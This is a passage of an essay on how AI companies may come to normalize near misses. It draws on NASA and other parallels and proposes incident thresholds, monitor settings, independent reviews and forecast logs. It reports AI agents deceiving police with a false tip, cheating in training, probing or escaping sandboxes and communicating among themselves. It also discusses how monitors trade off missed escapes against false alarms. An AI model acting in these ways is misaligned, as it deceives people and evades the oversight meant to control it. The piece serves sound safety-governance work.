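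Late discovery is weaker evidence of normalization, because people can't get used to something they haven't noticed. It took Anthropic about seven months to find its January incident. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. If someone at the company first saw the record near the end of those two months, the monitoring was poor. If someone saw it near the beginning, staff knew that an agent had misled the police and did not treat it as urgent, which would look much more like normalization.

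However, deciding not to look for incidents can also become normal. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterward.

### Tests that companies stopped

There is also good evidence that AI companies have responded to their near misses. After its July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practice tasks for rewards. Some of that training was still on hold at the end of August.

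These pauses came when the press and governments were watching. What Anthropic did earlier in the year is more informative, because no outside victim had come forward and few people would have known if it had done nothing:

- In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating.
- In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and it brought them back only once staff had fixed them.
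- From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

All of this comes from the company's own account, in which it admits that the security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. A company that stops for some problems may still come to treat others as normal. NASA halted shuttle flights for months over cracked parts and faulty wiring, but kept flying despite foam strikes. A forecaster should therefore ask which warnings did not lead to a pause, although companies are less likely to publish those.

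OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack and published its own detailed account. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that this was more disclosure than the law required. The column also quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and thinks the company should respond to the attack as if it had been its own incident. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Treating another company's near miss this way is a useful habit, because it is especially easy to dismiss as the result of that company's mistakes.

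The column also mentions a UK study in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. One more case of cheating is therefore unsurprising, and staff need some other way to decide which cases deserve a response.

### Deciding on the response beforehand

One remedy is to write down, before an incident, what counts as one and what happens next. For example, a laboratory's rule might be that if an agent reaches any system outside its test environment, staff stop all tests using that environment within an hour, and only a named person outside the project can restart them. With such a rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to judge in June whether a message board among agents was serious enough to stop a run.

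Anthropic already does part of this. When an agent aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the company's new monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to end any exercise in which an agent goes beyond the permitted scope. Neither measure settles when to stop all exercises, which is a more expensive decision and one people are more tempted to put off.

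Written rules are not enough, though. NASA had a ranked list of critical parts and a formal review before every launch. Vaughan argues that following these procedures convinced people they had done everything possible for safety. Nuclear regulators' thresholds have more force because an agency outside the plant does the scoring.

The main drawback of an early threshold is false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 tests a month, and agents try to leave the sandbox in 10 of them. The table compares two settings for a monitor, using invented error rates.

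| Monitor setting | Real attempts flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% of other runs | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.05% of other runs | 6 | 50 | 11% |

With the sensitive setting, staff would get about 17 alarms a day and find a real one about every three days. They would soon expect each alarm to be false. The strict setting raises fewer false alarms but misses four real attempts instead of one.

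The laboratory can avoid some of this trade-off by automatically ending every flagged run, which would lose only about 0.5% of the tests. Staff could then reserve their attention, and their power to stop all testing, for alarms that a second check confirms. They could also measure alarm fatigue by planting staged escapes among the alarms and counting how many their colleagues dismiss.

False alarms don't always make people complacent. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate, according to a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon describes. This is mildly reassuring about rare, disruptive alarms such as a complete halt to testing, but less relevant to an engineer who gets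 17 alarms a day.

### No loosening just after a limit is crossed

People are most tempted to change a limit when following it would mean giving something up. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers proposed not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

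Mulloy was objecting to a new limit, so a flat ban on last-minute changes would have supported his position. Under a better rule, anyone with a credible concern could tighten a limit at once, but nobody could loosen it until a fixed period had passed and people outside the project had reviewed the reasons. The same rule should cover deadlines and categories. If NASA had kept to its deadline for dealing with the foam, it would have had to act before Columbia flew.

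Waiting also avoids a bias toward looser limits, which arises even when every correction is right. Suppose ten limits should all be 100, but a laboratory has accidentally set five at 80 and five at 120. Events that measure 90 cross only the strict limits. If staff reconsider only the limits that events have crossed, they will raise those five to 100 and leave the others at 120, so the average limit rises from 100 to 110. Reviewing all ten on a regular schedule would fix the loose limits too.

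The drawback of this rule is that a laboratory sometimes has to obey a limit it knows is wrong, perhaps for weeks and while competitors carry on. It could allow exceptions, but NASA kept flying with eroded O-rings by waiving its own requirements. A laboratory that does allow exceptions should at least count them, since a growing number is a sign of drift even when nobody feels worried.

It should also specify who has to prove what. After a serious incident, testing could remain paused until someone shows that it is safe to resume, for example by rerunning the incident with the repair in place. Without a standard of this kind, the demand to prove safety would be impossible to meet, and staff would soon find ways around it.

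### Reviewers who don't depend on the project

NASA's internal and external safety reviewers might have stopped its drift, but both were poorly placed to do so. Vaughan explains that the internal staff relied on the agency for money and authority, and could not run tests that might challenge the engineers' conclusions. The external panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Neither group was likely to hear about a problem unless engineers had already classed it as serious.

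METR's proposal for AI companies would address most of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They would also check whether the company's planned fixes deal with the causes.

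METR acknowledges that an investigation like that could take weeks or months, by which time the company may be using a newer model. Narrower first reports could give outsiders the basic facts sooner. The access is also a security risk, because more people would handle unreleased models and records of successful attacks. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack got six days on site and could not run the main model, so METR is asking for considerably more access than OpenAI has allowed so far.

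### Recording the forecast before the repair

An easier measure is to write down a forecast after an incident but before anyone fixes the fault. It should record how likely staff thought an incident was the day before it happened, how likely they think another is now, and how much they expect the repair to lower that chance. Otherwise staff tend to remember only the final, reassuring estimate, and nobody can check later whether the repair lowered the risk as much as they assumed.

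Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of an escape in any quarter at 2%. An agent escapes, and staff raise the estimate to 8%, then lower it to 2% again after a repair. The same thing happens in the next two quarters. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, but if the chance had been 2% throughout, three or more escapes in a year would happen only about once in 32,000 years. Looking at all three escapes together makes it obvious that the repairs have not worked as well as staff thought, which is hard to see when they examine one incident at a time. NASA's engineers examined O-ring and foam damage this way, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was surprised by how long the agency took to assemble data on trends.

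Keeping the log takes little time, but it can be uncomfortable. A written forecast that another escape was likely would be awkward in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer vague language. People may also pick numbers that justify what they already plan to do, which is a reason to have someone outside the project make a separate forecast.

None of this works unless employees report what they see. Gaskell's *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes a study of hospital staff and psychological safety (how safe people feel speaking up). Psychological safety made almost no difference to whether staff would report a near miss that had stayed far from harming a patient, but it had a very large effect when the event had nearly harmed someone. Employees who are afraid to speak up are thus most likely to keep quiet about the near misses that came closest to harm, which are the ones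 that do most to counter complacency.

Dillon and Tinsley regard the failure to hold managers accountable for near misses as a lost opportunity to learn, but managers who expect punishment will report fewer near misses. A laboratory could judge managers on the decisions that led to an incident and give them clear credit for reporting it quickly. Managers may not trust this until they have seen a colleague report something embarrassing and keep their job.
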